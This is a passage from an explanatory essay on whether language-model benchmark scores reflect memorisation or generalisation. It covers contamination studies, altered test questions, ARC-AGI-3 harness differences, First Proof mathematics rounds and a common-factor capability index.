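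It is less clear why the leading models' scores fell so little. They may have learned the skill so well that having seen the test makes no difference, or their developers may have removed the test from the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models.

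A newly written test can end up in training data once its questions are no longer private. The Scale AI team had to send the GSM1k questions to the developers of commercial models to test those models, and it promised to publish the questions by June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a later benchmark of 2,700 expert questions, with an additional private set for measuring how closely models have fitted the public one.

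### How large a gap has to be

Scores also vary by luck. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score and the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For accuracy p on n questions it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the model takes two separate tests of that size, the standard error of the difference is √(0.95² + 0.95²), or about 1.34 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only for gaps above about 2.6 points. A fall of 8 points is well above that threshold, but a fall of 1 point is little evidence of a real difference. In a comparison of 25 models, one should be expected to pass the threshold by luck.

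If each new question is an altered version of an old one, the tester can compare results pair by pair, which can detect a smaller gap than comparing two unrelated sets of questions. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions right only in the original version and 20 right only in the altered one. The gap is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is √(50 + 20) / 1,000, or about 0.84 points, because the other 930 pairs have the same result in both versions and don't add to the difference.

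### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 tests of 100 questions each.

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical new set. Memorisation could explain this, but so could a difference in difficulty. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to score lower on the new ones. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on the new questions, while the scores of Gemma2-9B and several others dropped more.

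Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names did. This could mean models had memorised particular calculations, or that the new sums were harder. To make the second explanation less likely, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original range and checked that models could do the arithmetic.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasises how much the scores varied between its 50 test sets. The best and worst differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But this variation is no larger than chance would produce. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions would have a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18. The variation does show that the models had not fully mastered some templates, solving them in some sets but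 not in others, since a model that always solved some templates and never solved the rest would get the same score on every set.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the falls do not describe current systems, but researchers still use the method. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) applies templates to several languages and notes that reasoning remains difficult to separate from memory and from sensitivity to wording.

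### Familiar wording with a different solution

A tester can also keep a question looking familiar but change what it requires, as in the earlier task that redefined π as 462. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this by adding a remark that looks relevant but isn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

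Accuracy fell for every model when an irrelevant remark was added to the question, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models copy familiar solution steps instead of reasoning.

Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Almost every number in a school word problem matters, so a reader may take the remark as a hint to leave the small kiwis out. A drop in scores on these questions is also poor evidence that a model memorised GSM8K, because the remark could mislead a model that had never seen the test. The drop does count against the fourth step of the inference, since success on ordinary word problems did not predict success on these.

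### One puzzle with different numbers

Most of these doubts concern whether the altered question is harder. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle simple enough to avoid them. The puzzle is "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. N and M are never above 7, so changing them doesn't change the steps or the difficulty.

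GPT-4 tried each version of the question 60 times, and got one version right almost every time and another wrong almost every time. The difference is too large to be luck, since the standard error over 60 attempts is at most 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4o averaged 59% across all the versions, and many other models never answered correctly.

Nezhurina and colleagues then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on these, whatever numbers the questions used. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps.

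Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved it almost every time. It did badly on a close variant that the researchers had not yet published. They suspect that the original had leaked into the training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle. Its accuracy on that puzzle rose from near zero to nearly perfect, but stayed low on the variant. The experiment shows that a leak could produce this pattern, not that one occurred. A month is also a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data.

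Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better than ordinary ones. On three related puzzles, the largest ordinary models averaged well below 20%, while most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. Their accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the puzzle, and it varied as much for models trained by reinforcement learning as for models that had only imitated written reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied little, although outsiders cannot rule out that their training data included similar puzzles.

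The next table compares scores on competition mathematics with scores on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings.

| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90.0% | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 72.6% | 0.3% |

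The model in the last row solves most competition problems but almost never solves the puzzle. The puzzle's answer is a small number that random mistakes would sometimes produce, so the model probably misread the puzzle the same way each time.

These results are strong evidence that high benchmark scores do not guarantee success on simpler problems. They are weaker evidence of how often such failures occur, because the puzzles are all similar, which Nezhurina and colleagues list as a key limitation. The models tested are also old by now.

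### Whether people do worse too

Defenders of language models often reply that people also make mistakes on altered versions of familiar questions. Many people give the intuitive wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, a misleading question that Wen and colleagues used to test models. If people's scores fell as much as a model's on the altered questions, the drop would be better evidence about the questions than about the model.

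Few results from people are available for comparison, however. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary as the models did, but they did not measure this. For GSM1k, the Scale AI team gave 14 people 15 minutes on each test, and the participants solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.

That result suggests the new problems were no harder, but the difference of 0.29 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.39. With so few people, the new problems could still have been roughly a tenth harder. The experiment also measured speed on two sets of unfamiliar problems, so it does not show how people react when a question they know well changes. Testing this directly for the kiwi questions would require giving the same versions to people and models.

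### Reworded questions in the training data

Test questions can also leak into training data unnoticed if they have been reworded. Developers usually clean their data by searching for exact matches. The filter for GPT-3 searched for 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a test, and the one for GPT-4 searched for a shared string of 50 characters. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. Suppose a training document contains a problem in which Ana sends each of two cousins a three-page letter every Monday and Thursday, and the task is to find how many pages she fills in 52 weeks. Both filters would miss this copy, even though the calculation is the same.

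Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded copies of questions from MBPP, the set of basic Python tasks. The two filters removed 0.10% and 0.27% of these copies, and all the methods the team tried removed only 0.57% combined. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that cleaning also leaves behind solution fragments, discussions of the questions and synthetic examples based on them.

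Searches that allow similar words flag more test items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 that only such a search flagged. One match is a sentence explaining that charges in a direct current flow in one direction. It is debatable whether an ordinary statement of physics should count as contamination, as with the textbook chapter on multiplication.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured the effect of reworded copies by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the other half, which had no copies in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on texts similar only in topic made almost no difference.

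They then tried a more realistic number of copies, four of each question in 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the other half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning without copies, in all three models. For OLMo 3, part of that gap arose because the model fine-tuned without copies got worse during training.

If training on copies of some questions helps equally with new questions in the same style, scores will not fall on a matched test such as GSM1k. A model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k has not simply memorised the answers, but its developers may still have trained it on many problems of that type. The third step of the inference is meant to exclude such test-specific training, which a matched test cannot do.

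Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different test from the same field. When they did this, the gain on MuSR did not carry over to a set of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance on those anyway. Training on copies of MBPP questions raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something more general about programming.

### Questions newer than the model

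Questions written after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, even in reworded form. South Korea's university entrance exam has new questions every year. According to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 reading and mathematics questions in the November 2026 exam, in what it estimated was under five minutes.

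The score is impressive, although a perfect result on 74 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. It is good evidence that the system had not memorised the answers, provided that it could not look them up. A reporter can check the answers only once the official key is public, so a careful tester would turn off web search. The new questions may still resemble those in earlier exams, in which case the test would be close to in-distribution for a model trained on past papers.

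The weaker results show that a low score can mislead. The free version of Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not read a chart and a graph in the exam files. The free version of ChatGPT answered 32 of 46 mathematics questions correctly and only two incorrectly, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. The Korea Times says that the scores are not a ranking of the systems, because settings and tool use differed. To test for memorisation, a tester would also need to give each system an older exam under the same conditions and compare its scores on the two exams.

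### Reliability on groups of related questions

Current models do well on simple questions but still fail some of them unpredictably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google with 544 elementary prompts in families of four related prompts. For some prompts the model has to count objects in a picture, and for others it has to follow a rule for handling symbols.

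The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to get a whole family of questions right, they averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% on whether they could succeed within four attempts, so most of their failures were not due to a lack of ability.

Random errors alone would produce much of the drop from about 97% to 85.8%. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). It gets sixteen in a row right, or four attempts at each of four prompts, 61% of the time. A family score of 85.8% therefore does not show that the model has trouble moving from one version of a question to another.

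A tester has to repeat each prompt to tell unreliability from a failure to generalise. A model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on exactly the same prompt is unreliable, and novelty can't be the cause because the question hasn't changed. The model has failed to generalise if it is always right on one prompt and always wrong on a close variant, as GPT-4 nearly was with the questions about Alice's family.

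The choice of questions also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a prompt that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts, and they kept prompts where a failure would look absurd. Their results therefore do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as naming the colours of letters in a neon sign, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Misreading a picture is a different weakness from being unable to apply a known method to a new problem.

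Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* likewise presents the benchmark as a test of consistency. The researchers wrote the starting prompts themselves and published only about a fifth of the set, so the high scores probably don't come from memorised answers. But training data thoroughly cover counting mugs and adding small sums, so these scores are not evidence that a model goes beyond its training either.

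## Unfamiliar games and new mathematics

Google's test of elementary prompts measures how reliably models do familiar tasks. Other tests use problems that are unfamiliar to everyone, including puzzle games with undisclosed rules and mathematical problems without a published solution.

### Hidden puzzles

Chollet built ARC-AGI so that neither a system nor its developers would know the test puzzles in advance. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of puzzle in which the first grid has separate horizontal bars of various colours and the second has the same bars joined into a vertical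 stack.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps the puzzles for official scoring private, so memorising the published ones doesn't help directly. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its report on the latest version, describes how a developer could get round this without seeing a private puzzle. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. After millions of repetitions, the training data might cover the possible puzzles so densely that the private ones are familiar too.

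The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of plain numbers, the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the scores. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

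### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

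The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a rare attempt to measure novelty instead of judging it by eye, but it doesn't compare the games with any model's training data.

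The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps a further 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which makes practice on the public games less useful. The games for commercial models pass through the developers' servers during a test, which creates a small risk of a leak.

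The score depends on how many actions the model needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by a typical player among those who completed the level. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than h. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the typical player scores 25%. A model that matches the typical player on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

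The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of about ten people finished each one. But OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
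| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure is from a revised edition of the foundation's report. The first edition put the best score at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By either figure, the best models went from almost complete failure to solving most of the games in about six months, so the March results did not show a lasting limit of language models.

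### What the two September scores measure

Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are for the same private games, but they come from different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness preserves only the notes the model chooses to write down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

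OpenAI had pointed out this difference two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says its own products use both settings.

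The third step of the inference requires that success is not due to outside help, so what a harness contributes matters. The foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had worked out a strategy that suited some games, so the 97.1% reflects their ingenuity as well as the model's ability.

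The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies no strategies for the games. It only keeps the model's earlier observations and reasoning, so the 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do with a working memory. Human players also remember their earlier moves, which makes the comparison with people fairer in this respect than in the standard harness. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans.

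The standard harness has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. Outsiders can read those notes, but not the reasoning that the adapter preserves. With either harness, the model runs on its developer's servers, where it could use tools that testers don't see, so the claim that Astra had no other help rests partly on trust.

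The results at different reasoning settings suggest that memory explains most of the gap.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning effort setting hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. If a model can discover the rules of nearly every game when it keeps a full record, its failures in the standard harness are mostly failures to write good enough notes. Poor note-taking is a weakness, but it is different from being unable to learn an unfamiliar game.

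Comparing models across harnesses exaggerates progress. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. Even a shared harness can give an uneven comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the official tests had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Claude's.

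### What practice on similar games would mean

The private games were probably not in Astra's training data, but similar games may have been. The format has been public since March, and a developer could commission thousands of games in it to train on. The private games would then be much like fresh examples from the training source, so the test would be close to in-distribution.

In that case, the model would still have to discover the rules of a game it had never played, so its skill would be real. But the score would not show that it can handle a kind of task nobody prepared it for. ARC Prize tries to apply Chollet's stricter standard, under which a problem must also be new to the developers, and hidden games alone cannot guarantee that.

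Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls such targeted training plausible, though nobody has shown that it took place. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, about the same as two competing models, and its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

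Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less. The pattern could reflect training aimed at one format that had some wider benefit, or a general improvement that happened to suit ARC-AGI-3. Testing on additional unfamiliar games could distinguish the two explanations, as could Anthropic describing the training data.

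How far practice on similar puzzles can carry a model is easier to measure when researchers do the training themselves. In their October 2026 study, Nishat and colleagues used programs that each generate endless variations on one puzzle, with new colours, positions and grid sizes but the same rule. They call the puzzles from one program a family. They fine-tuned three small models on many families and then changed the test. These are the results for the best of the three on the first comparison, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters:

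| Training | Test | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Many puzzle families | New puzzles from the same families | 54.4% |
| Many puzzle families | Original ARC-AGI evaluation puzzles | 3.5% |
| Small grids | Small grids, same families | 68.5% |
| Small grids | Large grids, same families | 24.3% |
| Large grids | Large grids, same families | 65% |
| Large grids | Small grids, same families | 51.4% |

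The fall from 54.4% to 3.5% doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the original puzzles are harder as well as newer. The 3.5% is also a generous figure, since it is the best result from several checkpoints. The test on larger grids gives clearer evidence because the rules stay the same. A model that had learned to stack bars should be able to do so on a larger grid, yet accuracy fell by 44 points. Part of that drop is due to the longer input that a larger grid requires. Results were uneven even on new puzzles from the same families, where the model scored 54.4% overall. It did well on roughly 50 families and solved almost nothing in many others.

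The answer format also affected scores. A larger model in the study, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, solved 33.7% of the puzzles when it drew the answer directly and 59.0% when it wrote a program to produce it. A single score therefore underestimates what a model has learned if the answer format hinders the model. Nishat and colleagues say that their results do not show an absence of abstract reasoning.

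The study bears on the dispute about Opus 5 and Astra because it suggests that practice on a couple of hundred puzzle types is not enough, at least for a small model. A developer who relied on practice alone would need a much wider range of puzzles or a model that learns more from each example. A 2025 result suggests that practice can help if the model also adapts during the test. A team from the chip company Nvidia won the foundation's competition on version 2 with a score of 24%, using a model of 4 billion parameters that they trained on artificial puzzles and then, during the test, on the examples in each new puzzle.

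### Learning from repeated play

A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to learn its rules within a few minutes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether models learn over a much longer period, from playing the same game repeatedly. The test uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough of that part takes a person two to four hours.

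The models received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and played the game 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement. They finished far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

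GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could have learned to avoid more damage and to try more varied decks. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so avoiding damage leaves more time for everything else. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round, the two models lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst and they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment.

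Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, an effect it called modest. A later guide with more specific steps had a larger effect. The models could therefore play better using lessons that someone else had drawn, but they could not find those lessons from their own games.

Epoch AI concludes that AI systems remain "fairly limited by their training distributions", but its evidence for this is indirect. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would not know it from training, though it could not check the training data. It also expected the models to do better on their first playthrough than many inexperienced people, which suggests that they applied an unfamiliar rulebook fairly well. The result mainly shows that the models failed to improve with experience, which could in principle happen on familiar tasks too.

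The harness may also have held the models back, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI used a simple one, though a few informal trials with more advanced software brought no significant improvement. The models are also older than Opus 5 and Astra. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so its failure at Earthborne Rangers is poor evidence about how Astra would do. A repeat with Astra would show whether a model that quickly learns the rules of a small game can also learn strategy over many long games.

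### Problems without a published answer

Mathematics allows a stricter guarantee than a hidden game, because the answer to a problem nobody has solved cannot be in the training data. A careful tester would still search the literature, since a forgotten paper might contain a solution that nobody has connected with the problem. Even if the answer is new, the training data may contain the methods, partial results and solutions to similar problems, as it would in the proposed relativity test.

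Most mathematical benchmarks use problems that somebody has already solved. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. A faulty argument can still reach the right answer, as with the two letter operations that gave the same result in either order, so checking the final answer does not show that the argument was sound.

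First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, sets problems that require proofs. The problems come from the contributors' research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the solutions. The project has run three rounds.

| Round (2026) | Who took part | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anyone, for a week | No formal grading | At least six of ten problems solved by all the entrants together |
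| June | Four systems | At least two specialists per solution, four grades | At least seven of ten problems passed at least once |
| October | Five systems, 24 hours for all ten problems | Two or three specialists per solution, scores from −1 to 1 | Nine of ten for the best system |

The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* says that some solutions from the first round were almost impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much of the work an AI system had done alone and how much mathematicians had steered it, so the third step of the inference was in doubt.

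For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, testing GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) contains the problems, the AI solutions and the referees' reports. The referees did not know who had written each solution, and they rated it as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians.

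In the third round, released on 14 October, an incorrect proof could receive a negative score, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the penalty accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. A convincing but false argument can take a specialist days to refute, so a system that gives up when it can't find a proof is more useful than one that always submits something.

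*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil got nine problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three, and the open-weight system Humanize none. Siege, which is based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the problems and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil, Astra and MerLean could search the web, where they could have found methods and related results but not the contributors' solutions.

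*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed, so the rise from six to nine across the three rounds is not a like-for-like comparison. Ten problems are also too few for fine comparisons. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra is two problems, or 20 percentage points. Even if the two systems disagreed on only those two problems, the standard error of the gap would be √2 / 10, or about 14 points.

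### Known methods in new proofs

None of these systems could have recalled a finished proof from its training data, unless someone had already published an equivalent result that went unnoticed. The proofs are therefore much stronger evidence against simple memorisation than any score on a public test. It is harder to tell whether they go beyond recombining known methods.

The referees in the second round found mixed evidence that the AI went beyond existing work. According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), for three problems the AI's argument differed from the contributor's own. But several solutions used other people's work with so little credit that referees would have called it plagiarism from a human author. A chart from Harvard FAS also shows that some solutions needed revisions for inadequate citation and others for mathematical errors.

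The missing citations are direct evidence that at least some proofs relied on published ideas. They also make originality harder to judge, since a referee has to trace an uncredited step to its source before deciding whether it is new. A proof that differs from the contributor's isn't necessarily original either, because many problems can be proved in more than one way, and both proofs may use standard techniques.

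Mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques, so recombination is not a criticism in itself. The small models failed to apply even two familiar operations in a new order, whereas a proof that satisfies specialists needs many steps, each suited to a problem that nobody had solved in public. The experiments on small models gave no reason to expect compositional generalisation at this level. It still falls short of finding a method that is missing from the training data, an ability that OMEGA's transformative problems were meant to test and that First Proof does not isolate. First Proof's third round also accepted only problems with solutions of at most twelve pages, which excludes results that need a long new theory.

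### Successes without a count of failures

Developers also announce solutions to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI says in its article about ARC-AGI-3 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, but doesn't describe how anyone checked the proof. The conjecture is that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, some collection of closed loops in the network uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI also says that Astra has contributed to solving long-standing open problems.

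A correct proof of an open problem is an achievement however many other problems the system failed to solve. But the number of failures matters for the fourth step of the inference, that success predicts success on other new problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems, it will solve about ten, and an announcement of those ten could look much like one from a developer whose model solves nearly everything it tries. The number of attempts at each problem matters in the same way, as with pass@k.

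The choice of problems can also mislead. Some problems are open despite many attempts, and others because hardly anyone has looked at them. A system good at finding and combining published results might solve many neglected problems and none of the heavily studied ones. A list of successes doesn't separate the two kinds unless it includes how much effort people had already spent on each problem.

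First Proof avoids much of this difficulty because the organisers fix the ten problems before the systems see them and publish the failures as well as the successes. The contributors still choose which problems to submit. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* removes that choice by testing models on conjectures drawn at random from the mathematical literature. If the researchers also fix the number of attempts and have specialists check the proofs, the share of conjectures solved would be an estimate of how often a model succeeds on the problems mathematicians leave open.

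## Whether scores on known tests predict results on other tasks

Researchers can rarely draw tasks at random from everything a model might face, the way they can with mathematical conjectures. Instead, people usually look up a model's scores on existing benchmarks and assume that if they are high, the model will do well on other tasks. This assumption is the fourth step of the inference, and comparing scores across tests is the most direct way to check it.

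### One number for each model

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different fields. If this tendency is strong enough, one number per model can summarise most of the separate scores. Statisticians call this number a common factor, and they find a similar one in people's results on intelligence tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts such a number on every model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model one capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

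score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula reproduced these scores as closely as possible. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy test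 of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

The table applies the formula to four models, using their estimated capabilities. The second test is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
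| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 10% |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 10 points on one test and 55 on the other, although the difference in capability is the same. The formula also gives a model's capability from its score. If a new model scores 75% on the invented test, its capability is 2.5 + ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 3, or 2.87, and the formula predicts that it will score 95% on WinoGrande.

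R², the measure of fit used for the accuracy lines, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Those scores went into the fit, so the average shows that one number summarises them well, but not that it predicts scores left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues came closer to a real prediction with data from METR, a research organisation. METR measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and the logarithm of this time on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison was 0.62, so combining benchmarks gave a better prediction than using a typical single one.

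The index does not capture what individual models specialise in. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to general capability, and the second, which he named "Claudiness", is high for models that are good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

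A more basic limit is that the index cannot predict how any model will do on a kind of task that nobody has tried. The formula needs a benchmark's difficulty and slope, which researchers can estimate only after testing other models on that benchmark. Once they have those estimates, the index can predict how a new model will do on it.

### Why scores rise together

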